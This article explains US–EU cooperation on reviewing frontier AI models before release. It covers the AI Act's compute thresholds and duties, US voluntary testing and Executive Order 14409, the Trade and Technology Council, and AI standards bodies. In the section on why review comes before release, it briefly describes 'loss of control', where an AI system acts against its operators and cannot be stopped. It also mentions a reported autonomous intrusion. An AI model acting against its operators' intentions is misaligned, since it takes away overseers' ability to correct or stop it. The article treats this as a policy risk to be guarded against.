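# US–EU cooperation on frontier AI and the review of powerful models before release

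## Frontier models, pre-release review and the bodies responsible

The United States and the European Union have tried since 2021 to coordinate their policies on artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that effort now concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability when they are built. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft a contract, and other companies can build products on it. American companies make most frontier models and people in both the US and the EU use them, so authorities in both have reason to find out what a new model can do before its developer releases it widely. This examination is called pre-release review, whoever carries it out. The EU approaches it through a binding law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), while the US federal government relies on tests that companies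 agree to voluntarily.

### Why before release

American and European officials worry about overlapping sets of dangers. The US government's main civilian testing office concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to its page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists radiological and nuclear incidents, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.

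For cyber attacks, the case for early review is mostly that it can give defenders a head start. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to the people who patch them and to the people who exploit them. If hospitals, banks and utilities can use it some weeks before everyone else, they can fix many of the flaws before attackers have the model. With biological and chemical weapons, the concern is instead that someone who has obtained working instructions keeps them whatever the developer later does to the model, so filters and other safeguards help most if they are in place from the start.

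Pre-release review matters for loss of control because a model is easier to contain before release. While the model is only on its developer's own machines, the developer can cut its internet access or switch it off, whereas a wide release multiplies the users and tools connected to it. Tech Policy Press reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, called an incident in late July 2026 the "first autonomous intrusion on record".

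A regulator loses more by waiting until after release if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then download a copy and try to remove the safeguards. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to it can add a filter or withdraw the model later. EU lawmakers wrote in an explanatory recital to the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that compliance measures may be harder to apply after an open release. When the Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, American government testers could still assess it, but no authority could have recalled the copies.

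A model can do harm before its release, inside the company that is still developing it. The AI Act's duty to assess risks therefore covers development as well as sale and use.

### Which models count

"Frontier" is a relative term, too imprecise for a legal definition. The AI Act first defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

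Within that large group the Act marks out a small one: general-purpose models with systemic risk. These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among them. For a common type of language model, the European Commission approximates the training computation as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token of training text (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, comes out almost exactly on the line:

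6 × (100 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) ≈ 1.02 × 10^25 operations

Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, running at half their peak speed, would need about 24 days for it.

The Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy for capability but prefers it because developers can estimate it easily. Computation depends on the amount of training text as well as the model's size. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more computation than one with 3.8 billion because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. Under the counting rules, a developer that distils a large model, by training a small one to imitate it, need not count the computation that went into the large model.

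The Act therefore treats the 10^25 threshold as a presumption, and models on either side of it can be reclassified. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced. It may not argue that good safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties, not as grounds for exemption. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

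President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created the US category of "covered frontier model" for models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold on a classified benchmark. The definition does not take computation into account. The US and European categories will often cover the same models, but they can differ. For example, a model with exceptional skill in virology but modest skill in hacking would fall only in the European category.

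### Three kinds of review

"Pre-release review" covers three arrangements with very different legal force, and treating them as one causes much confusion in transatlantic debate.

One kind of pre-release review, used in the EU, legally requires the developer to test its own model and answer to a supervisor for doing so properly. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyber attack. Article 52, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, also requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold. Because developers plan their computing well ahead, the notice can be due before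 training begins. At that stage the Commission receives an estimate of the computation and has no model to test.

The closest American equivalents are state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is almost identical, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. Both laws are in tension with a December 2025 presidential order that aims to override state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, though many legal experts doubt that a president can do this without Congress.

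The US federal government relies on voluntary testing, in which public officials examine the model itself, but only with the developer's permission. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had agreements for testing before release with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Executive Order 14409 added a second voluntary channel, through which a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other chosen organisations receive the model. The EU's AI Office can also evaluate models itself, but it has legal powers as a supervisor and does not need the developer's permission.

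The third arrangement is a licence, without which release is forbidden. Medicines are regulated this way, and a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it. Neither the US nor the EU has such a rule for frontier models. In early May 2026 there were reports that the Trump administration was considering some form of pre-clearance, but the June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This means only that the order itself does not create such a power, and it leaves open what officials might do under other statutes.

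Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that believes it has met its duties can release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval. *Article 93* (European Commission edition) allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the model stays available unless the Commission acts. People sometimes mistake these corrective powers for a licence, but a licensing system would keep the model off the market until the regulator approved it.

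### Who is competent for what

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the AI Act's rules on providers of general-purpose models, including frontier models. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does this work, and the Act's references to the Office count as references to the Commission. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can send the Commission a formal alert about a model.

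National authorities in the member states supervise most other AI. Their role depends on the difference between a model and a system, which is a finished product with a model built into it. If a Spanish firm builds a recruitment tool on an American company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a Spanish authority supervises the tool. If the American company builds the product itself, the AI Office generally supervises both. An amendment of July 2026 gave the Office exclusive responsibility for systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the model (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). The amendment also put AI in very large online platforms and search engines under the Office. It excluded several fields, including law enforcement, border management and the administration of justice.

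Responsibility in Washington is more scattered. The body with the most direct European counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It negotiates the voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations and is industry's main point of contact in the government. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and it signed the agreements of May 2026 as CAISI. NIST's page now gives it a third name, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI", apparently because of a presidential order renaming the technology. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA rushing to carry out the same order.

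According to the NIST page, CAISI tests models and also represents American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This creates a tension in all its work with Europeans. An AI Office official who wants to compare test methods with CAISI is talking to technical colleagues who also have orders to resist some of the rules the AI Office enforces. That need not prevent technical work, but it gives each side a reason to watch how the other uses the results.

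The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence service, handles the classified side, and its director decides which models are covered frontier models. The Treasury has an unexpectedly large role, perhaps because banks are obvious targets. It leads the design of the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, together with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It also leads a clearinghouse through which government and companies coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute patches. That part of the order mentions the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only as one of the bodies the lead agencies must consult.

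The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, decides which American technology needs a licence before it can go to foreign buyers. Export licensing does not restrict a product's release in the United States, but a refusal can affect a European customer in much the same way as a ban. The White House sits above all these bodies. The president issues the orders, and advisers such as the National Cyber Director help set the threshold for covered models. A European negotiator who reaches an understanding with CAISI has therefore not reached one with the NSA or the officials who control exports.

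### Four degrees of cooperation

Cooperation between authorities set up so differently can stop at any of four depths. The examples here are invented ones.

- **Exchanging information.** The AI Office tells CAISI that a provider has reported a serious incident with a model on sale in both markets.
- **Using common methods.** Each office measures hacking ability with the same tasks and the same scoring rules, but runs the tests on its own.
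- **Testing jointly.** Staff from both offices examine one model together and agree on a single write-up.
- **Accepting the other's results.** The AI Office takes CAISI's finding on biological weapons in place of a test of its own, an arrangement known as mutual recognition.

Exchanging information is difficult because much of what each side knows comes from companies under promises of confidentiality, which the AI Act and the American order both require. Developing common testing methods requires less trust but more scientific work. The United States has stayed in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, alongside eight other countries and the EU, which works to improve the science behind such tests. That science still needs much improvement. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expected that outside evaluators' methods might at first be inconsistent.

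Accepting another authority's results is by far the hardest, because both sides must assess the same risks and each must be able to see how the other did it. The AI Act requires an assessment of risks to the EU as a whole, including risks to fundamental rights, while the NSA's benchmark is secret and measures only cyber capability. The American order provides for sharing the resulting assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate, but has no provision for sharing them with foreign governments.

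## Joint work from 2021 to 2024 and the break of 2025

Between 2021 and 2024, American and European officials coordinated their AI policies mainly through the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a standing series of meetings between US cabinet members and European commissioners. US and EU leaders set it up at a summit in Brussels on 15 June 2021, according to the European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council* page. The idea came from Europe, and Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy?* credits Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, with the groundwork. The EU wanted better access to the American market after the trade disputes of Donald Trump's first term, and neither side had the political support to reopen talks on a full free-trade agreement.

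Ministers of the Trade and Technology Council met six times. The Secretary of State, the Secretary of Commerce and the Trade Representative chaired for the United States, and two executive vice presidents of the Commission chaired for the EU. Between meetings, officials and invited experts worked in ten groups, the first of which handled technology standards, including those for AI. None of the Council's agreements had legal force. The Commission still had to ask the member states to endorse its joint statements, as it did in November 2022 when it circulated the Council of the European Union's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022). Congress had no vote, which made agreement easier but let a later president drop the work without repealing anything. Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, considered the Trade and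 Technology Council the main transatlantic platform for AI policy but thought it could achieve less because it was non-binding.

The EU–US Trade and Technology Council first met in Pittsburgh in September 2021. According to SWP, a Berlin research institute, both sides wanted an alliance on "democratic technology" but already differed on how to regulate the biggest digital companies. In response, the Council worked on the definitions, measurements and research that underlie the laws, rather than on the laws themselves.

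### The Joint Roadmap of December 2022

The fullest statement of that approach is the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI*, dated 1 December 2022, one day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The roadmap assumes that two governments with different laws can still measure the same things in the same way. It acknowledges that the two sides might disagree about who must assess an AI system's risks, whether the law should require a risk-management system, and how much to leave to voluntary action.

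The Roadmap had three strands. The first was a shared vocabulary. The second was cooperation on international technical standards and a public online repository of metrics and methods for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy. Both sides would agree on the criteria for including entries, but the entries would not bind either side's regulators. The third was monitoring, with "interoperable" tests, whose results each side could read and compare, and a tracker of known and emerging risks based on incident reports.

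The paper explained why such tests are hard to write. Accuracy alone cannot show whether a system is fit to deploy, because that depends on where people use it. A program that misses one tumour in twenty might be useful as a second reader of X-rays but dangerous as the only one. The paper added that the technology was moving quickly and that large deep-learning systems show complex behaviour and "emergent capabilities", which was the closest its discussion of testing came to frontier models.

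For all this the Roadmap prescribed three expert groups, each with a work plan, and a list of short-term and long-term objectives without dates. Science|Business' *EU and US set out plan to create rules of the road* (2022) reported criticism that the plan did too little to protect democracy and human rights. A more practical weakness showed up later. When ministers met for the sixth time, at Leuven in Belgium in April 2024, the AI section of the White House's statement 

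on the meeting, *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), announced an updated list of terms but did not mention the repository or the tracker. Ministers still described the Roadmap as something to make progress on. There is no public sign that either side ever tested a model with a method taken from it.

### The shared list of terms

The shared AI vocabulary got further than the rest of the joint work. The first edition, with 65 terms, came out at the fourth meeting of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council in May 2023. Outside experts could comment for four weeks that autumn, and the Council's group received 34 contributions. The second edition, the Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, came out at Leuven with 13 new terms and 24 amended ones. Nobody had commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, which the group took as evidence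 of an emerging consensus. With so few contributions, the lack of comments may only mean that nobody felt strongly about those terms.

Some of the definitions connect the two legal systems. The group adopted the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wording for "AI system", and EU lawmakers based the AI Act's definition on the same text. But in the first edition the experts had said they were not aiming for full harmonisation, and they left out terms that legislators on either side were still debating, so as not to interfere. This excluded many of the terms on which legal duties would depend. The second edition's table of contents includes "large language model" and "deep fake" but neither "general-purpose model" nor "systemic risk", the terms used to determine which developers owe the AI Act's strictest duties.

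At least one authority, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, quoted the list's definition of accountability in the notes to its *Glossary of Terms*. The list did not prevent later disputes over terminology. In November 2026, EU countries raised concerns about an American plan to expand Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains. Their complaints included vague definitions and a clash over the term "superintelligence", according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

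### Building models together while the data stays put

On 27 January 2023, the State Department and the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, signed an arrangement for joint research on AI "for the public good". *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2023) lists five fields: extreme weather and climate, emergency response, health, the electric grid and agriculture. None of these concerns the safety of frontier models, but the arrangement is relevant here because it called for the two sides to build something together, not just exchange papers.

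Its designers had to work around European privacy law, which restricts the transfer of personal data to the United States. Hospitals or grid operators may also have their own reasons for not sending records abroad. A senior American official explained in Inquirer's *White House and European Commission to launch first-of-its-kind AI agreement* (2023) that American data would stay in the United States and European data in Europe, while a joint model would learn from both.

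One way of doing this is federated learning. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the changes and returns an improved model to everyone, and the cycle repeats. A hospital in Lyon and one in Boston could improve the same diagnostic model without exchanging patient records. The method does not guarantee privacy. The German Marshall Fund's *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work* points out that an attacker may still identify people by combining datasets, and that standards of anonymity differ between jurisdictions.

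The work that followed was slow. The two sides held an online workshop on using digital twins, detailed computer simulations of real systems, to adapt to climate change. By the Leuven meeting, the joint working groups had agreed on what to deliver, defining "critical milestones" for extreme weather, energy, emergency response and reconstruction. The weather group, whose project page the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) hosts, chose two use cases in early 2024 and was exploring ways to improve tropical cyclone forecasts. The German Marshall Fund's paper later urged policymakers to revive the arrangement's work, which suggests that it had lapsed. There is no public sign that any forecaster, hospital or grid operator used a jointly trained model.

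### The dialogue between the AI Office and the US institute

At Leuven, the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, also committed to a dialogue on benchmarks, potential risks and future technological trends. This was the Council's only agreement between the two bodies that would later deal with frontier models. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice president who co-chaired the meeting, said the work was "not just testing" but also covered methodologies and how to interpret each side's regulatory approach, according to Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency.

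The first technical meeting took place at the Commerce Department in Washington on 11 July 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the American institute, and Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, led it. They discussed three subjects, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024):

- watermarking and other ways of showing that a picture, recording or text came from an AI system;
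- computing infrastructure owned or run by governments;
- AI for societal good, in particular weather modelling.

Academics and civil society representatives joined the session on watermarking. Government participants came from bodies such as the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Forecasters from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also attended.

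The three subjects did not include testing frontier models. This is understandable, since neither office had much to test. The American institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The AI Act entered into force the same month, but its duties for general-purpose models applied only a year later. If the offices had met on the same terms a year or two later, they would have had models, legal powers and results to discuss.

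The stated results were slight. The two offices said they were both interested in exploring good practice for watermarking, promised more scientific exchange on the risks of synthetic content, and repeated their ambition to build an international network of similar institutes. The network formed in November 2024 and outlasted the bilateral dialogue as a place for technical work. The watermarking discussion produced no common standard that either side required companies to follow.

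### Two wider commitments

The US and the EU also joined two agreements with other countries. The first grew partly out of the Council. At its May 2023 meeting in Luleå, Sweden, Vestager proposed a voluntary code of conduct that AI companies could adopt while legislators were still writing laws. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies in which the EU also takes part, pursued the idea through the Hiroshima Process, named after the city that hosted its summit that year. G7 leaders issued the code on 30 October 2023.

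The Hiroshima code sets out eleven recommended actions for developers of advanced AI. The most relevant here is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a model's development, both before and after release, including through independent outside testing. Others include publicly reporting what a model can and cannot do and protecting its weights against theft. No authority checks whether companies comply. At Leuven, the US and EU jointly encouraged companies to apply the code.

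Companies have used the G7 code of conduct more than anything the Trade and Technology Council produced. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme in which developers answer a common set of questions about how they follow the code. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The answers give officials in several countries the same basic description of each company's practices, but the companies write the descriptions themselves. Developers that sell frontier models in Europe have since been expected to provide more under the AI Act and its Code of Practice.

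The other agreement is a treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. The United States and the EU both signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature in Vilnius. Parties agree to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to maintain ways of assessing and reducing risks.

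The convention has large gaps as a basis for pre-release review, though. It binds public authorities and private companies acting on their behalf, but lets each country decide whether to apply the same obligations to other companies or address their risks by other means. It exempts national security. It also generally exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. An unreleased frontier model on its developer's servers would usually fall within that exemption.

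The convention enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. At the end of 2025 it was not in force, and the United States and the EU had both signed but not ratified it. Signing alone does not oblige either to carry out the convention's main duties.

### What changed in 2025

The Council's future was already in some doubt before the US election of November 2024. Inside Trade reported from Leuven that nothing guaranteed its survival past the US and EU elections. According to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), the Heritage Foundation, a think tank close to Trump, considered the Council ineffective, and some Democrats also criticised its inefficiency. A Harris administration would probably have reviewed it too. Despite its name, the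 Council rarely dealt with the trade questions that the EU had hoped to settle there.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed on the same day the G7 issued the Hiroshima code. The order had required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report the training and their safety test results to the government. It was the closest thing the federal government had to a European-style reporting duty. The AI Safety Institute remained in place after the policy that had led to its creation was revoked.

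Three weeks later the French government hosted an AI summit in Paris. About sixty countries and organisations, including China and the EU, signed its declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. The UK said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" but "by building", as quoted in the German Marshall Fund's account of the year.

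In line with the new priorities, NIST told its partner scientists in March 2025 to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and to prioritize reducing ideological bias. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI and changed the institute's mission from advancing the science of AI safety to evaluating and enhancing American innovation. European officials still had a counterpart, but the word "safety", under which the two offices had begun their dialogue, had become politically awkward in Washington.

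America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, extended the change to diplomacy. The plan argued that too many efforts by international bodies had promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, and it listed the G7 and the OECD among the bodies active in the field. It did not name the Hiroshima code, but the description very likely included it. The plan also instructed CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for risks to national security. The administration therefore still supported testing, but it objected to other governments turning concerns about AI into obligations for American companies.

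### The American case and the European reply

Vance argued in Paris that a rule meant to restrain the leading developers may protect them from competitors, because large companies can afford compliance departments and small ones often cannot. He suggested that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, a government should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. He added that strict rules at this stage could stifle a technology whose benefits people had hardly begun to see.

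American officials also object that Europeans write the rules while American companies do most of the work of complying. If a rule proves useless, it burdens few European developers, and the Americans it does burden cannot vote out the people responsible. Fines add to the grievance. In the second half of 2025, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion and Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under its competition and platform laws. The State Department has also called the EU's plans to reduce its dependence on foreign technology protectionist.

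The most persuasive objection to making frontier model tests a legal duty is scientific and doesn't depend on suspicion of European motives. The testing methods are immature, as the Roadmap in effect admitted. If a legislature requires a poor test by law, companies may go on performing it long after researchers have found a better one. Voluntary agreements are easier to change. Washington's complaints about censorship are much less relevant, since they concern the EU's rules for social media and not tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

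Europeans have conceded some of this. The 2024 report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recommended lighter regulation, and the Commission has since been simplifying several digital laws. But the EU rejects the idea that the United States should have a say in whether those laws exist. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in June 2026 that the EU and its member states have a sovereign right to regulate any economic activity on their territory. The United States exercises the same right when it requires German carmakers to meet American crash standards.

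Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice president in charge of technology, plays down the difference. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, she argued that Europe sets rules in advance and America often reaches the same result through lawsuits, according to Boursorama's *Régulation de la tech* (2026). She added that American states now have hundreds of rules on AI, whereas the AI Act gives companies one rule for the whole European market. She also cited a survey in which 80% of Europeans considered strict rules for AI important for safety.

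Her point about a single market answers the complaint about burdens fairly well, at least for a company that would otherwise face 27 national laws. The comparison with lawsuits works better for social media, her main example, than for frontier models. A court can order a platform to change its design and compensate its users, but it can do little about a pathogen that someone has already made with a model's help. Both governments accept the case for early review but disagree about whether it should be voluntary for developers.

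### Which channels survived

The Council's ministers never met again after Leuven, although their next meeting should have taken place in late 2024 or early 2025. Senior officials reviewed the Council's work in Brussels on 16 September 2024, when they stressed continued collaboration on AI and also discussed undersea cables, plastics recycling and digital identity, according to the European Commission's *EU and US high-level officials meet to take stock of ongoing cooperation* (2024). In March 2025, PISM predicted that the new administration would ignore the Council rather than formally abolish it, which is what happened. The EU still uses the format with India, and their Trade and Technology Council held its third meeting in July 2026, according to The Tribune's *India, EU reaffirm strategic partnership at 3rd Trade and Technology Council*.

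Specialised channels fared better. Both sides remained in the international network of testing institutes. Financial regulators also kept meeting, and discussed the use of AI in financial services at the EU-U.S. Joint Financial Regulatory Forum (2026) in Brussels that June. Both channels can continue without presidents and commissioners agreeing on the purpose of regulation. The German Marshall Fund advises Europeans to build on this by presenting joint work as addressing catastrophic risk or cybersecurity instead of "AI safety", and by talking to state authorities in California and New York as well as to Washington.

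Political trust has meanwhile declined, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, identifies Trump's attempt to acquire Greenland in early 2026 as the turning point for European officials. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), which draws on workshops Scott ran, also found that the trust deficit had widened that year. Scott thinks the two sides' digital policies are moving closer, but that neither side can risk admitting it in public.

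Talks on a replacement for the Council began in this climate. The Council had left each side's laws alone, but the new talks turned to how the EU regulates American companies. In March 2026 Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, said that Washington wanted a new dialogue to cover European technology rules that American companies find too burdensome. The German newspaper Handelsblatt then reported that the two sides were considering a joint body that would involve Washington in how the Commission enforces its rules against American companies, in return for lower tariffs on European machinery, special vehicles, steel and aluminium. InfoCom's Greek account of that report, *Διάλογος Βρυξελλών και Ουάσιγκτον για την εφαρμογή ψηφιακών κανόνων* (2026), attributes the appeal of this arrangement to the Commission's wide discretion over enforcement, which means the EU could make concessions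 without amending a law.

The Commission confirmed the talks but said its platform and competition laws were not open to negotiation. At the end of April its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that Brussels had agreed to a digital dialogue but could make no concessions on its legislation, according to a Ukrainian report, Європейська правда's *Брюссель і Вашингтон домовились про новий діалог щодо цифрового ринку* (2026).

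Roberto Viola, the Commission official who had opened the July 2024 technical dialogue, led a delegation to Washington at the end of June 2026. The agenda included AI, cybersecurity, chips, digital trade and the protection of minors online, according to the Armenian-language account *Բրյուսելը հակադարձում է Թրամփի տեխնոլոգիական սպառնալիքներին* (mitk.am, 2026). The Commission described the visit as a dialogue about a possible future dialogue.

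## Technical standards and joint testing, 2021 to 2026

While their governments argued about regulation, some engineers and officials on both sides went on writing standards for building, managing or testing AI, and others ran the same tests on the same models in several countries and compared the results. The Joint Roadmap of 2022 had relied on both to keep the two legal systems compatible, but a standard can have a much stronger legal effect in the EU than in the United States.

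### How a European standard gains legal force

EU product laws usually set goals and leave the engineering to standards. The AI Act does this for high-risk AI systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. They include software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. For example, the Act requires these systems to be appropriately accurate but gives no figure or way of measuring accuracy, leaving that detail to a harmonised standard.

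In May 2023, before the AI Act was law, the European Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write the standards for it. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced that request after legislators had settled the Act's final text. The new request lists ten topics, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

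A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, then drafts the standards. European national standards bodies appoint its experts, so an American company that wants a say needs one of those bodies to appoint one of its people. The European Commission can advise on the drafts but cannot write them. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that seven of its officials were observing the committee without a vote, five of them from the AI Office's compliance unit. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and how the standards fitted together.

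When CEN and CENELEC deliver a finished standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and the original request. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. A company that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. An uncited standard doesn't give this presumption, however many companies use it. A company may use another method, but then it has to prove that the method satisfies the law. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after a standard is cited, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

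By late October 2026, EN 18286 was the only AI Act standard with legal effect. It covers a provider's quality management system, meaning how a company assigns responsibility, controls changes and keeps records. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. Following the standard gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026). CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates its effect in announcing that it "changes everything". The maker of a recruitment tool could follow EN 18286 fully and still have to show separately that its training data are sound and that a person can overrule the tool.

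This arrangement gives private experts a lot of influence over rules with legal effect. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting. The European Commission answered that the work needs industry's technical knowledge. It also cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. Outsiders cannot easily check that proportion because CEN and CENELEC do not disclose who employs the experts, and the Commission has no access to the information either. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) was published on 27 November.

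### Voluntary guidance in the United States

NIST writes guidance that no federal law obliges companies to follow. Its main document on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who in the organisation is responsible for risk.
- **Map:** work out where people will use the system and whom it could harm.
- **Measure:** test and track the risks.
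- **Manage:** decide which risks to treat first, and treat them.

Each organisation chooses which parts to use and how much risk it will accept. CAISI adds more specialised guidance on testing, including a draft on automated benchmarks that it released for comment in early 2026.

Other laws can give voluntary guidance some force. California's law on frontier models requires large developers to describe how they take national and international standards into account, and a Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a defence to some companies that follow NIST's framework and discover a violation themselves. Neither law gives companies the presumption of conformity that European standards can provide. A government can also rewrite voluntary guidance for political reasons. In its AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change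 from the framework. No single government could order such a change to a European standard, because European standards need wide agreement, which is also part of why they take so long.

The EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework set out similar processes for managing risk. Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks, estimate them, reduce them, and repeat this process throughout the system's life. A company that has worked through the framework's Map, Measure and Manage functions will have done much of this already and can reuse its records. It may have to add an analysis of risks to fundamental rights, since European law protects some rights that American law does not.

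The EU AI Act and NIST's framework match badly on conformity assessment. Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a provider must complete a formal check, sign a declaration of compliance and put the CE mark on the system. For some systems, an independent body must carry out the check. NIST's framework has no equivalent step or pass mark, and NIST issues no certificate, so an American company could follow all of the framework and still have nothing that a European authority would accept as a completed assessment.

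### The international committee

American and European experts also write AI standards together in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Countries take part through their national standards bodies, and the American one, ANSI, runs the secretariat. The EU has no vote, but many of its member states do. Some people can work on both international and European standards. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), published by Luxembourg's standards body, ILNAS, describes one national commission that gives local companies access to both SC 42 and the European committee, JTC 21.

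The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023 and describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation has policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, and that it corrects the faults it finds. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The certificate covers how a company is run rather than the safety of any particular model, so an official would learn almost nothing from it about whether a new model can help someone make a pathogen.

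An international standard could have spared companies a second set of paperwork. The 2025 request allows CEN and CENELEC to base European standards on ISO and IEC texts, but only if those texts are compatible with the AI Act's definitions and aims and with "Union values". The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty, because the two differ fundamentally on what "risk" means and what the management system is for. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation normally considers in relation to its own objectives, so a chatbot that embarrasses its owner is a risk. In the AI Act, risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm to other people, which may not include the owner's embarrassment.

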